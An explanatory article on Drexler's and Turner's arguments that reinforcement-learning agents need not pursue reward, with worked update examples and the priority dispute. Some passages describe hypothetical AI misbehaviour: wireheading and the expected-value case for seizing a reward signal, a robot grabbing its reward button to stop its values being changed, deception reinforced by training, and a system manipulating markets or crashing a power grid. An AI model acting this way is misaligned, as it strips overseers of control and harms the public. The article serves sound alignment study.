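# Drexler's argument that reinforcement learning systems are not reward-seeking agents

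## Reinforcement learning and the picture of the reward-maximizing agent

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains AI systems by scoring their behaviour. A system acts, an automated process gives the result a numerical score, called the reward, and a training program changes the system's parameters to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. RL has produced programs that play Go and Atari games, and AI companies now use it to train language models, with an automated grader scoring the text a model writes.

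The word "reward" suggests something that a system receives and wants, and some writers on AI safety have reasoned on that basis. K. Eric Drexler disputed this view in a short section of *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a long report on advanced AI. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, made a closely related argument in 2022 without having read Drexler's. Three claims are easy to confuse here: that the training program does not seek reward, that reward does not measure what an agent values, and that trained agents do not pursue reward. A reader can accept the first claim and still doubt the third.

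### The training loop

The policy is the part of the system that acts. It is a function that maps the system's observations to an action, or to a probability for each possible action. In most modern systems the policy is a neural network, whose parameters are the strengths of its connections. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, call the policy the core of an RL agent because it alone is enough to determine behaviour.

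In each round of training, the training system places the policy in an environment, such as a game, and records the observations, actions and rewards until the episode ends. For each action, it then adds up the rewards that followed to get the return. Where a task has no natural end, the training system usually shrinks later rewards by a fixed factor per step so the sum stays finite. With a factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps ahead counts for about 0.39.

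Returns matter because the reward for a good action often comes much later. In chess, the natural scheme is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else, so every move before the last gets a reward of 0 and has to be judged by the result. Working out which moves deserve credit for the result is the credit assignment problem. Once the training system has even a rough answer, it adjusts the parameters and the loop starts again.

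### One update in numbers

The simplest policy-gradient method, called REINFORCE, shows where the reward goes. (Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters directly, in the direction that should raise the expected return.) Take a policy with two actions, left and right, and a single parameter θ. The probability of going right is 1/(1 + e^−θ), which is 0.5 when θ is 0. After each episode the training system applies this rule:

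θ(new) = θ + α × G × (d ln π / dθ)

Here α is the learning rate, G is the return, and π is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took. The last factor measures how fast the logarithm of that probability rises as θ rises. For this policy, that factor equals 1 minus the probability of going right after a move to the right, so it starts at 0.5.

Suppose the policy goes right, the reward is 1, and the episode ends. With a learning rate of 0.1, the parameter θ increases by 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and the probability of going right rises from 0.5 to about 0.512. A second rewarded move to the right raises it to about 0.525, and after a hundred such moves it is about 0.90. A reward of 0 on the first move would have left θ unchanged, while a reward of −1 would have moved it to −0.05 and reduced the probability to about 0.488.

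The trainer used the reward once in this calculation, as a multiplier, and the policy never received it as an input. Half the reward with twice the learning rate would have produced the same policy. Trainers also commonly subtract a baseline, such as the average reward so far, from each reward before using it. With a baseline of 1, the reward of 1 would not have changed the policy. Sutton and Barto ran a learner of this type on a task with ten actions and random payoffs, and found that raising the average level of all the payoffs by 4 had no effect on the learner.

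A designer can also give the policy the reward as an observation, but the update does not require this. In Sutton and Barto's diagram of a complete agent, the state of the world is an input to the policy, while the reward changes the policy.

### Reward as what the agent wants

Drexler was responding to a picture in which RL systems are agents that seek to maximize reward, and reward is something like a utility function. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes according to how much an agent prefers them. An agent that assigns 1, 0.6 and 0 to three outcomes will choose a gamble between the best and the worst over the certainty of the middle one whenever the chance of the best is above 60%. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that any agent whose choices among gambles meet a few consistency conditions must act as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function.

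The theorem requires less of an agent than it seems to. Drexler points out that an agent that does nothing satisfies it, as does an agent that acts only once, since neither can make inconsistent choices. The theorem also does not specify what the utility function is about, so an agent could rank outcomes by the number of patients cured or the number of stamps in a drawer. The picture of the reward-maximizing agent adds the assumption that the agent ranks outcomes by the reward signal.

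Sutton and Barto's textbook describes RL in terms that suggest a reward-seeking agent. They define RL as learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal", call maximizing total reward over the long run the agent's "sole objective", and compare rewards to pleasure and pain. In the preface to the first edition, they describe the field's founding idea as "a learning system that wants something". Most of the methods they cover also estimate how much reward will follow from a situation or an action and choose actions by those estimates, so "picks the action with the highest expected reward" can describe a real step in the computation.

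Two features of the textbook's language weaken the inference to a trained agent that wants reward. Its "agent" usually includes the learning rule that revises the policy, whereas the thing a company deploys may be the policy alone, with learning switched off. And Sutton and Barto themselves warn that "reinforcement learning" names both a problem and a class of methods for solving it, and that failing to separate them causes many confusions. Maximizing reward is the statement of the problem. What a given method leaves inside the network is a separate matter. (Turner later criticized the textbook's wording on similar grounds.)

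Sutton and Barto's reward hypothesis links reward and utility more exactly. It holds that all goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a reward signal. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) count it among the field's dogmas, though they grant that the word is harsher than they intend. They cite Bowling and colleagues, who showed that a standard reward function can express a set of preferences if and only if the preferences meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms and a fifth about timing. One of the axioms requires ranking every pair of outcomes, which someone who thinks happiness and justice are incomparable cannot do.

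So reward and utility are mathematically related, but the preferences in this result are those a designer wants to specify. The result gives the conditions under which a reward function can encode a goal. It does not establish what a policy trained on that reward will pursue.

### AIXI, a reward maximizer by definition

A purer source of the picture is AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised. At every step, AIXI receives an observation and a reward. It does not know what environment it is in, so it considers every computer program that could have produced its observations and rewards so far, given its own actions. It gives shorter programs more weight, with each extra bit of length halving a program's weight. AIXI then calculates the total future reward for each course of action, averaged over the weighted programs, and takes the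 first action of the best course. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) says that AIXI "tries to maximize its total future reward".

In the worked update, an outside trainer used reward to adjust a parameter. AIXI instead receives reward as an input, predicts future reward, and chooses actions based on its predictions. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) derives AIXI from a general utility-maximizing agent by defining the agent's utility as the reward it receives from the environment. If wanting something means ranking outcomes by it and acting on the ranking, then AIXI wants reward.

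Researchers also treat AIXI as the upper limit of machine intelligence. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* introduces it as an optimal reinforcement learning agent, and holds that most known facets of intelligence can be formulated as maximizing some utility function. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) proposes to measure a machine's intelligence by the reward it would collect across all computable environments, with simpler ones counting for more. The perfect agent on that measure is AIXI, which always takes the action with the greatest expected future reward. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still presents AIXI as the upper bound. Anyone who thinks of real RL systems as crude approximations to AIXI will naturally expect stronger systems to want reward more single-mindedly.

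The mathematics alone does not support that expectation. Nobody can run AIXI, because its equation is computable only in the limit, which means that a program could produce better and better approximations to the answer without ever showing when they had settled. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* adds that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car operated by AIXI, because it would start with no knowledge of Earth. More importantly, AIXI maximizes reward because Hutter defined it to, not because a training process gave it that goal, so the theorems about AIXI are not evidence of what goals training gives a network.

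### Wireheading

A reward-maximizing agent that could reach its own reward signal might take control of it and set it to the maximum. This is called wireheading, after wires that stimulate the pleasure centres of a brain. Sutton and Barto's textbook framework rules it out by assumption. They place the computation of reward outside the agent and beyond its power to change arbitrarily, because the reward defines the task. But a real reward signal comes from a physical machine, and a capable enough agent might gain control of it.

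Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, drop the assumption. They model an agent that is part of its environment, so its actions can change its own policy or reward function. They take an RL agent's utility function to be the discounted sum of its rewards, each between 0 and 1. They write that such an agent "may find a way to short circuit the reward signal" and collect the maximum reward for behaviour its designers consider undesirable. They class this as an extreme case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

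Suppose a reward-maximizing agent has a discount factor of 0.99, so that a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 100. Honest work earns 0.6 a step, worth 60. Seizing the reward signal takes ten steps that earn nothing and then yields 1 a step, worth about 90. If a failed attempt means shutdown and no further reward, the agent does better by trying whenever its chance of success is above roughly two in three. Tighter security can push the chance below that threshold, but the agent still has a reason to look for an opening. An agent that valued the finished task would have no such reason, since seizing the signal leaves the task undone.

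The question matters for safety because an agent that wants reward has a motive to take over whatever issues it, whether software or a person with a button, and then to stop anyone from regaining control. Such an agent behaves well only as long as good behaviour is the best available way to get reward. Self-preservation and acquiring resources, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists among the subgoals that serve a wide range of final goals, would help it keep control of the reward signal.

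A reward scheme can fail without this motive. Sutton and Barto warn that a chess program rewarded for taking pieces might learn to take them even when doing so loses the game. The update rule alone can explain this, since training makes rewarded actions more likely. But to wirehead deliberately, an agent has to foresee that controlling the reward signal would bring reward, and act for that reason, perhaps without having done anything similar before.

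Everitt and Hutter do not show that trained systems are reward-maximizing agents. They concede that practical agents are rarely the ideal reasoners their model describes, and they caution against reading too much into it. They use the model anyway because, they argue, any intelligent agent has an incentive to come closer to the ideal, so agents may converge on it as they grow more capable. That may be right about how well agents reason, but it gives no reason to think that their goal is reward.

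### The report on AI services

Drexler's objection to the reward-maximizing agent was part of a broader objection to picturing advanced AI as a single rational agent. His report *Reframing Superintelligence*, published by the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2019, grew out of documents he had shared between 2016 and 2018, largely in response to discussions among AI safety researchers. Its thesis is that AI can match and surpass human ability across the board as an expanding collection of services, each performing a bounded task, and that these can include a service that develops new services. He called this comprehensive AI services. A translation system, for example, could draw on deep knowledge of history, chemistry and human psychology but only translate text. The thesis allows for agents, but Drexler (2018) said in a talk of the same title that they "are not central, they are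 products". Reinforcement learning (RL) seems hard to fit into this view because the textbook account of it begins with a complete, goal-seeking agent. In Section 17 of the report, Drexler answers that developers can use RL as a tool for building the components of services. In Section 18, he addresses the remaining concern that an RL system is by its nature an agent in pursuit of reward.

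## The argument of Section 18, claim by claim

Section 18 is less than four pages long, and most of its subsections are a paragraph or two. Drexler uses examples from research practice to support his claims about the training system and about what reward measures. His claim about what trained agents value matters most for safety, but he supports it with little more than a sentence.

### The training system does not seek reward

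Drexler distinguishes three levels that the phrase "RL agent" conflates. Developers build a training system, which he calls the RL system. This system produces an agent, and the agent performs a task. He describes each level as "distinct in its implementation and implicit goals".

In a program that learns an Atari game, the agent moves the paddle. The training system does everything else in the training loop, including issuing the rewards. Drexler counts running agents as "a training cost, not a source of reward to the training system itself". A training system that reached an equally good policy in half as many games would be better, even though its agents would have collected less reward.

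The update code also has no step that looks for other ways to increase the reward. Even if the rewards were stored in a file that the training system could edit, it would not edit them, because it only computes parameter changes from the rewards it receives.

RL training need not produce an agent. Drexler lists researchers who used RL to train attention mechanisms, which select the parts of an image that a network processes, and to control how a network uses an external memory. Others used it to design the architecture of new networks, and an image classifier designed this way only classifies images.

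Drexler adds that RL algorithms themselves have improved through research, not in response to reward. If the algorithms can be seen as competing, he argues, it is for developers' approval. Developers consider an algorithm's novelty and promise as well as its current results when deciding whether to keep, modify, discard or publish it.

This is the best-supported claim in Section 18, since anyone can check it against the code. It is also modest, because the fear of wireheading is about a trained agent that can plan, and a training system that seeks nothing could still produce such an agent.

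### Reward is not utility

Drexler's main argument that reward is not utility relies on the fact that developers of RL systems routinely rescale some rewards and not others. Multiplying all of an agent's utilities by the same positive number leaves its choices unchanged, but multiplying only some of them can change what it chooses.

Suppose one network learns two games. A success earns 1 point in the first game and 1,000 in the second. The return multiplies the parameter change, so other things being equal, a success in the second game moves the parameters a thousand times as far, and the network barely learns the first game. A developer who wants the network to play both games well divides the second game's rewards by 1,000. If the rewards were utilities, this would drastically change the agent's preferences. Before the change, the agent would have given up 999 successes in the first game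 for one in the second. Afterward, it would trade them one for one. But the developer's goal and the rules of both games have stayed the same.

Drexler takes his example from DeepMind's work on agents that play many Atari games, but the report has an unfilled placeholder where the citation belongs. He almost certainly meant *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (Hessel, Soyer and colleagues, 2018), which appeared a few months before the report. Hessel and colleagues trained a single network on 57 Atari games and adjusted the scale of the learning signal both between games and during training, as Drexler describes. They took the adjustment method from *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) and extended it to many games at once.

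For each game, the system keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the returns, and converts each return G to (G − μ)/σ before computing the update. These values vary widely between games. The running mean, for example, passed 2,500 in Crazy Climber but never rose above 15 in Bowling. A network trained on the raw scores reached a median of 0.3% of human performance across the games, compared with 107% for one trained with the adjustment.

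The scale also changes during training. If returns in some game have a standard deviation of 1,000 points early on and 50,000 once the agent plays well, an extra 1,000 points counts for 1 at first and 0.02 later, even though nobody values those points any less.

Within a single game, however, reward looks much more like utility. The rewards add up to the return, which training raises, and Hessel and colleagues define the agent's objective as finding a policy that maximizes it. At any given moment, subtracting μ and dividing by σ preserves the ranking of outcomes within a game, and a utility function allows that kind of change. The Atari network also never has to choose between games. The exchange rate between Bowling and Crazy Climber affects how strongly each game shapes the shared network, but it is never a factor in the network's decisions. Drexler's summary calls the rewards in multi-task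 systems "neither additive nor commensurate", but that is true only between tasks.

Within one game, developers do sometimes train on a number other than the score. They commonly clip every reward to the range from −1 to 1, so a 1,000-point event counts the same as a 1-point event. According to *Return-based Scaling* (2021), clipping makes some games, including Bowling and Skiing, impossible to solve because it removes the difference between large and small rewards. It has remained common because collecting many rewards of any size is a good way to play most Atari games. Developers who clip rewards still want a high score, and they clip because it usually helps them get one.

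### Shaped rewards

Drexler's other example is reward shaping, in which developers add rewards for intermediate steps so that an agent learns a task faster. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), illustrate it with a bicycle that has to reach a goal. Each move loses 1 point and arrival earns 100. A beginner that rides at random seldom arrives, so the developer adds 3 points for every move in the right direction. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so riding forward and back earns 1 point. The bicycle can repeat this indefinitely and eventually earn more than it could by arriving. Klassen quotes researchers who met this problem in a more complicated bicycle simulation in 1998. They had rewarded progress towards the goal without penalizing retreat, and their agent rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting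 point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. The developer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this to the reward for moving from state s to state s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor. If γ is 1 and the potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, shaping adds 3 points to a forward move and subtracts 3 from a backward move, so a round trip still loses 2 points, as it did before shaping. The additions along any route sum to the potential of the last state minus that of the first, so the total is the same for every route between the same two states. Ng and colleagues proved that additions of this form leave the best policies unchanged, whatever potential the developer picks. They also proved that any other kind of addition may change which policy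 is best, unless more is known about the environment.

One goal is therefore compatible with infinitely many reward functions, and the 3 points for a step do not measure what the step is worth. Drexler writes that shaping rewards are "conceptually distinct from the value of achieving the goal", but he means the value to the developer. The circling bicycle shows that reward can differ from what the developer wants. It shows just as clearly that the learned behaviour followed the sum of the rewards, so someone who suspects that trained agents pursue reward could also cite it.

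### Pooled experience

Drexler also argues that modern training makes it hard to say which agent a reward belongs to. Large training systems run many copies of an agent in parallel and learn from their combined results. In *Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay* (2018), hundreds of copies send their experience to one shared memory, and a single learner draws the most useful records from it. The copies follow different exploration policies so that they encounter a wider range of situations.

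Exploration of this kind can reduce the reward a copy receives. Suppose the best known action yields a reward of 1, and one copy spends a tenth of its steps on untested actions that nearly always yield nothing. That copy loses an average of about 0.1 per step. If it finds an action that yields 2, the next version of every copy can use that action. Developers account for the lost reward when they measure performance. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports scores from separate evaluator copies, which always take the action with the network's highest estimated value and whose experience the learner never uses.

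So a copy in training is often not doing what would earn it the most reward. That is weak evidence about what the agent values, because the training system typically imposes exploration through a rule, such as taking a random action every so often. The copies also run versions of one policy. If that policy had an aim, every copy would share it, and pooling their experience would not remove it.

### What trained agents value

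Between the Atari example and the passage on shaping, Drexler writes that rewards give information and direction to RL systems "but are not sources of value for agents". This claim does not follow from what comes before it, although its placement suggests that it does.

Suppose a training system tries a thousand policies on two games, rescales the scores so that both games count equally, and keeps the policy with the highest total. The running score is visible on the screen, and one policy reads the score and picks whichever action it expects to raise the score. If that policy has the highest total, the developers deploy it. The deployed agent then acts to raise its score, even though the training system sought nothing and the two games' rewards had no common scale until a developer gave them one.

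To rule this out, Drexler would need an account of which policies training tends to produce and why reward-seeking ones are not among them. Section 18 contains no such account. (Turner offered one in 2022.)

Agents that choose by estimated reward are an awkward case for both sides. Their learned predictions of reward guide their choices, which makes them sound as if they value reward, but those predictions are fixed once training stops. If someone then switched the reward off, or multiplied it by ten, such an agent would play exactly as before, unless it also received the reward as an observation.

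Drexler's wording varies, and the milder version is easier to defend. Later in the section he writes that RL systems "need not conform" to models of agents that seek utility-like rewards. His examples support this claim by showing that one can build, train and use an RL system without treating reward as anybody's utility. The claim leaves open how often trained agents come to pursue reward anyway, and the examples provide no evidence on that question.

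### Drexler's concessions

Drexler grants that reward-seeking RL agents can sometimes serve as models of utility-maximizing, self-modifying agents, and that researchers can benefit from dropping his distinctions and exploring such models. He objects that people treat the reward-seeking model as a description of RL in general.

Drexler ends the section with a warning, using an example he calls "unpleasantly realistic". An RL-driven system can read and write on the internet, has access to other AI services, and has the objective of maximizing the flow of money into certain accounts. It could bet that a share price will fall and then cause the fall by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid.

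The danger exists whether or not the system values reward. Training that strengthens whatever made money could gradually lead to market manipulation, and a planner whose only goal was a larger bank balance could choose it immediately. Keeping the three levels separate gives developers opportunities to intervene, such as testing an agent before they release it. Drexler concedes that these opportunities don't prevent accidents or abuse, and that "levels can be collapsed".

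### Agents that keep learning

Drexler does not explain how levels collapse, but the obvious way is for an agent to keep learning after deployment. According to Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the report in January 2019, Drexler has in mind a developer who trains an agent with an RL algorithm and then runs it without the algorithm, so that its behaviour no longer changes. Shah objected that this misses the usual worry, which is about agents that learn or plan while in use. Some agents have learned how to learn, and others keep updating online. Even an ordinary RL agent with access to an external memory could plan in ways that are separate from its training procedure.

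Some forms of continued learning preserve the distinction between levels. In Section 16 of the report, Drexler describes self-driving cars that send their experience to a central facility, where developers train an update and can test it before releasing it. Between releases, every car runs a fixed policy. This arrangement also improves safety. If a million cars share what they learn and developers correct new errors promptly, the chance that a particular car encounters a given error is at most about one in a million.

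Suppose the system had no release step and updated its own parameters after every action, using rewards from its surroundings. A programmer could still identify the update code and the policy as separate parts of the software, but the distinction between the levels would no longer offer developers most of the control it did before. They would have no finished version to test before use, and the agent's actions would influence which rewards it received and therefore what it became.

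A system can also keep learning while its parameters are fixed, and one of Drexler's own examples shows why this is a problem for his argument. Among the products that need not be agents, he lists RL algorithms developed by an RL system, a form of meta-learning. An RL algorithm changes behaviour in response to reward, so this product keeps responding to reward after its own training has ended. It might use reward only as a clue to which task it faces, without valuing it. But because the trained product is also the learner, Drexler can no longer cleanly separate a system that handles reward from an agent that does not.

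Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, made a similar complaint after several conversations with Drexler. Ngo thought meta-learning was very important and fit poorly into the services picture, and noted that many researchers expected to reach superhuman AI by training RL agents in simulated worlds, with few constraints on how the agents interact with those worlds. Developers could then use these agents as services, but the agents would not be bounded in the way Drexler predicted. The point also applies to Section 18, because calling an agent the product of a training system does not limit what the agent pursues.

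### The 2025 essay and its revision

Drexler returned to the subject in an essay, *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, which he sent to subscribers on 21 November 2025. In January 2026 he revised it substantially and renamed it *The Resource Frame*. The new title and text are more cautious, and the text states outright that AI systems can and do exhibit goal-directed behaviour.

The essay compares AI development with biological evolution. Evolution selects whole organisms for survival and reproduction, so every capacity an animal has exists because it served those ends. Drexler calls the drives toward such ends foundational. AI developers select parameters, architectures and training methods for how well they perform tasks, and a system's own persistence is not part of the objective. He therefore expects that AI systems will not, by default, develop a foundational drive to survive.

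According to Drexler, systems can develop "contingent agency", meaning goal-directed or self-preserving behaviour that results from particular conditions and design choices. His examples include training on records of human behaviour, designs that maintain persistent goals, and RL in which a system interacts with an environment. He distinguishes contingent agency from a foundational drive because developers and governments can address contingent risks through training methods, constraints on architecture and regulation, whereas a foundational drive would be part of the system's nature and harder to counter.

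Drexler covers reinforcement learning in a few lines of a footnote. He writes that the goals being optimized come from outside the system, in the form of reward functions, and that "rewards are parameter updates that don't sum to utilities". This is less precise than the 2019 text, because a reward is only one factor in a parameter update, and rewards within a task do sum to a return. He also makes the new point that learning to win a game does not make a system want to play it often, or even once.

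That point is sound for training that treats each game separately. A policy that wins 90% of its games, at 1 point a win, has an average return of 0.9 whether it plays ten games or ten thousand. An agent that wanted as much reward as possible over its lifetime would much prefer to play ten thousand, because it would expect 9,000 points instead of 9. Training on single games doesn't teach a policy to play more of them, though it may still teach the policy to pursue reward within a game. The argument also weakens as episodes get longer and include decisions about which tasks to start. Ngo raised such a case in 2019, describing an overseer that allocates work among other AI services and would probably need arbitrarily long episodes to carry out and monitor complex plans.

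The footnote lists RL among the ways a system might come to have goals. In 2019 Drexler wrote flatly that rewards are not sources of value for agents. By 2026 he was arguing about defaults and the burden of proof. He says that people who expect every sufficiently capable AI to be dangerous and autonomous need a universal claim, while he needs only to show that some designs avoid dangerous autonomy. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks reward-seeking is inevitable, but it doesn't help a developer who has trained a model with RL and wants to know whether it pursues reward.

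## Turner's 2022 argument and how it differs from Drexler's

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner offered an explanation for why training would tend to produce agents that pursue something other than reward. Drexler had not explained this. Turner's explanation is based on how rewards change the network being trained, and he developed it in conversations with Quintin Pope, another AI safety researcher. He was also correcting his own earlier view, since he had believed that RL agents try to maximize reward when he wrote his doctorate on RL theory.

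### Reward without the task

Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. In his example, a person fits the definition if they would rather have the brain's reward signal without eating pizza than eat pizza without the signal. The definition depends only on choices, so an agent could fit it without representing reward internally.

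Ordinary training rarely presents that choice. If a robot gets a reward whenever it puts trash in a can, and at no other time, it will behave the same whether it wants the trash put away or wants the reward. Its behavior will depend on which it wants only when someone offers it one without the other.

Turner claims that deep RL agents will not come to value reward "intrinsically and primarily", though he does expect capable agents to have a weaker, secondary interest in it. In a footnote that fits poorly with the pizza example, he guesses that most people, unless very hungry, would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over pizza without the pleasure. If pleasure were the brain's reward signal, that choice would make most people reward optimizers about pizza. Turner doubts that pleasure is the reward signal, but says he does not know how the two are related.

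### What a reward strengthens

In Turner's main example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Just before each press, the robot's network is processing the trash, using something like a rule to grab whatever its trash detector finds in the centre of its view. Credit assignment strengthens these computations about trash because they led to the reward.

The one-parameter policy from the earlier worked update needs only one more parameter to show this. Let the robot's probability of acting be 1/(1 + e^−z), with

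z = a × T + b × R

Here T is 1 if the robot detects trash within reach, and R is 1 if it predicts that acting will bring reward. Otherwise they are 0. Both weights, a and b, start at 0. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a reward of 1, the first update adds 0.05 × T to a and 0.05 × R to b. If the robot detects trash without predicting reward, a rises to 0.05 and b stays at 0. However often this happens, b doesn't change, so predicting reward has no influence on what the robot does. If the robot had also predicted reward each time, the two weights would have grown together, and it would have become more likely to act for reward even with no trash within reach.

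Turner accepts that this can happen. Someone who eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be becomes slightly more inclined to act for the sake of reward. But he sees no reason to expect such thoughts early in training. In a blue room, the robot could just as easily think that putting trash away leads to the wall being blue. This argument is reasonable for a robot that starts training with no prior knowledge, but much weaker for a language model that has read about reward before RL begins, as Turner conceded in 2025.

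Turner originally made a stronger claim in the essay, that agents that don't think about reward before getting it will not become reward optimizers, because credit assignment would have no such thoughts to reinforce. He later replaced this with the statement that a link between predicted reward and action is "only one possible direction of value formation". The two-weight robot is too simple to show the problem with the original claim. In a real network, an update also changes the parameters that compute features like T and R, so training can create new computations.

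### The reward button

Suppose the robot learns that the button causes the updates, and considers pressing it. Pressing it would reinforce the decision to press, so the robot would press it more often. Turner asks why the robot would want that, when all its past training has strengthened decisions about trash. He suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", which makes the button sound much less tempting.

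Turner also argues that the robot has a reason not to press the button. If it wants trash put away, it can foresee that pressing the button would make it care about the button and leave the trash where it is. Turner thinks people usually avoid wireheading for the same reason. The argument applies only to a robot that can foresee this effect. A robot that pressed the button by accident early in training would become more likely to press it again, so Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot understands what pressing it would do.

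One commenter applied this reasoning to an agent trained on human approval, and Turner endorsed the example. In this example, the agent first learns to be honest, then realizes that training would reinforce successful deception, so it avoids deceiving people. Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, doubted this because training in a complicated environment should also reinforce trying new things in case they turn out well, and an agent with that habit might try deception.

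Even a robot with no interest in reward might seize the button. Pope points out in a footnote to Turner's essay that it would probably want control of the button to stop anyone from changing its values. He classes this as power-seeking, not reward-seeking. The distinction matters for predicting what the robot would do with the button afterwards, but the person holding the button would lose it in either case.

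### Selection and evolution

Turner argues that policies don't necessarily want reward just because training keeps the ones that get high reward. Evolution selected our ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly their success in passing on their genes, both directly and through relatives. The same reasoning would wrongly imply that people's aim in life is to maximize genetic fitness.

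One counterexample shows that "selected for X" does not imply "pursues X", but not how often the two go together. Turner claims only that the selection argument is too weak on its own.

He replies more specifically that selection for reward also selects for whatever accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is always the only red object around, training selects equally for seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red objects. This stops being true when the three no longer coincide. Suppose a person rewards a robot by pressing a button, and sometimes presses it when the robot sweeps trash under a rug. A robot that works out what earns a press will collect more reward than one that just wants the trash gone. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objected that gradient descent would therefore tend to favour reward-focused policies over time.

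### Reward as a reinforcement schedule

Turner also argues that reward is a reinforcement schedule, not a kind of utility function. In his account, a reward for picking up trash builds the routines that recognize trash, approach it and put it away, and it doesn't have to represent how good a clean floor is. Like Drexler, he cites reward shaping as a counterexample to the utility view, though only in a footnote.

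Drexler's argument relied mainly on developers rescaling rewards between tasks, so it did not settle the case of a system trained on a single game. Turner's argument covers that case too, because a reward changes a system's parameters in the same way whether or not the rewards add up to a meaningful total. He also applies his argument to the error measures used in other kinds of training.

Still, a reward can express a developer's preference and also serve as a multiplier in training. For example, a developer who cares twice as much about bottles as about cans might give a robot 2 points for a bottle and 1 for a can. Turner's point about mechanism shows only that the robot need not inherit the developer's preference.

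Turner concluded from this that researchers should stop looking for objectives that are safe to maximize and instead ask how to grow good cognition inside the agent. Richard Ngo replied that rewarding an agent for lying still tends to make it less honest. Turner agreed with that common-sense point, so the choice of what to reward matters on his view too. But he doubted that anyone knew much about the details of how a reward scheme shapes an agent's thinking.

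### Where the two authors differ

Drexler writes about the training system and the developers around it, and he makes almost all of the case that a training system does not itself seek reward. Turner says little about that claim and does not discuss developers who revise or discard algorithms. The commenter who later told Turner about Section 18 thought this part of Drexler's view was worth adding. If reward is one adjustable part of a long development process, developers need not get it right on the first try in a single big training run.

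Turner argues for his view of what trained agents pursue, whereas Drexler only asserts his. Turner's claim is also stronger. He wrote that deep RL agents *will not* come to value reward above all, while the defensible version of Drexler's claim was that RL systems "need not conform" to the reward-seeking model. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who broadly agreed with Turner, would have softened "won't" to "won't necessarily". That change would bring Turner's wording close to Drexler's, and the trash example supports no stronger claim.

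Ngo disliked the title of Turner's essay because it implies that there is only one optimization target. In the comments, he proposed distinguishing the RL algorithm's target from the policy's target, and avoiding the phrase "the RL agent's target" because it could mean either. This is close to Drexler's distinction between the training system and the agent it produces. It also allows one to say that the algorithm's target is reward without contradicting Drexler, since the reward is the policy's, not the algorithm's own.

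### Who made the argument first

After the commenter quoted Section 18, Turner said he should probably read Drexler's report, since it "made these points well before I did". So Drexler made the points first but didn't influence Turner. Turner was also being generous, since he himself added the point about the role of credit assignment in forming an agent's values.

Chris van Merwijk and Evan Hubinger made a competing claim to priority for *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), which they co-wrote. The paper is about trained networks that pursue an objective, and the danger that this objective differs from the one used in training. Van Merwijk thought it already contained the whole basic conceptual point of Turner's essay. In a separate comment on the essay, Hubinger called the paper "extremely explicit" that researchers don't know how to get an agent that actually optimizes a specified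 reward function.

Turner answered that his essay argued not only that wireheading is improbable but also that reward functions and utility functions are different types of object, and he pointed out that the 2019 paper repeatedly calls reward functions objectives. Van Merwijk considered this a matter of terminology. The paper describes a deceptive network that gets reinforced because it understands its training, and he argued that nobody could make sense of this without seeing reward as something that reinforces computations. Turner accepted that the authors had a good implicit grasp of the mechanism, but he still thought they would have written the paper differently if they had fully absorbed it.

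Turner gave clearer credit to *Utility ≠ Reward*, an earlier essay which points out that an RL agent optimized by reward doesn't necessarily optimize for reward. When he reread it, he was pleasantly surprised and concluded that at least some people had understood these points before him. The general distinction between what training rewards and what an agent wants was therefore not new in 2022. Turner's contribution was to centre the argument on credit assignment and to predict that trained agents probably won't strongly optimize any reward signal.

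### Algorithms that plan

Some RL algorithms are proven to find the policy with the most reward. One of them, value iteration, keeps a table that estimates the future reward from every state and repeatedly updates each entry using those of neighbouring states. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1,000 that is 100 steps away is worth about 366 now, while a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth only 100. Once the estimates converge, the agent heads for the distant reward. In Turner's example, that reward is cocaine on the other side of the world, and the agent inevitably ends up there.

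Turner argues that such proofs have little bearing on real agents. For a system that learns by trial and error, their guarantees hold only if it keeps trying every action in every situation, and a robot that did so would soon destroy itself. The proofs therefore give no reason to expect that an agent that avoids exploring wireheading will end up doing it.

In September 2023, Turner added a note that the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, which work without a model that predicts the results of actions. These include REINFORCE and PPO, and AI companies have used PPO to train language models. He had already acknowledged that the choice of algorithm might affect whether agents come to value reward, but he thought his claim that reward is not utility held regardless of the algorithm.

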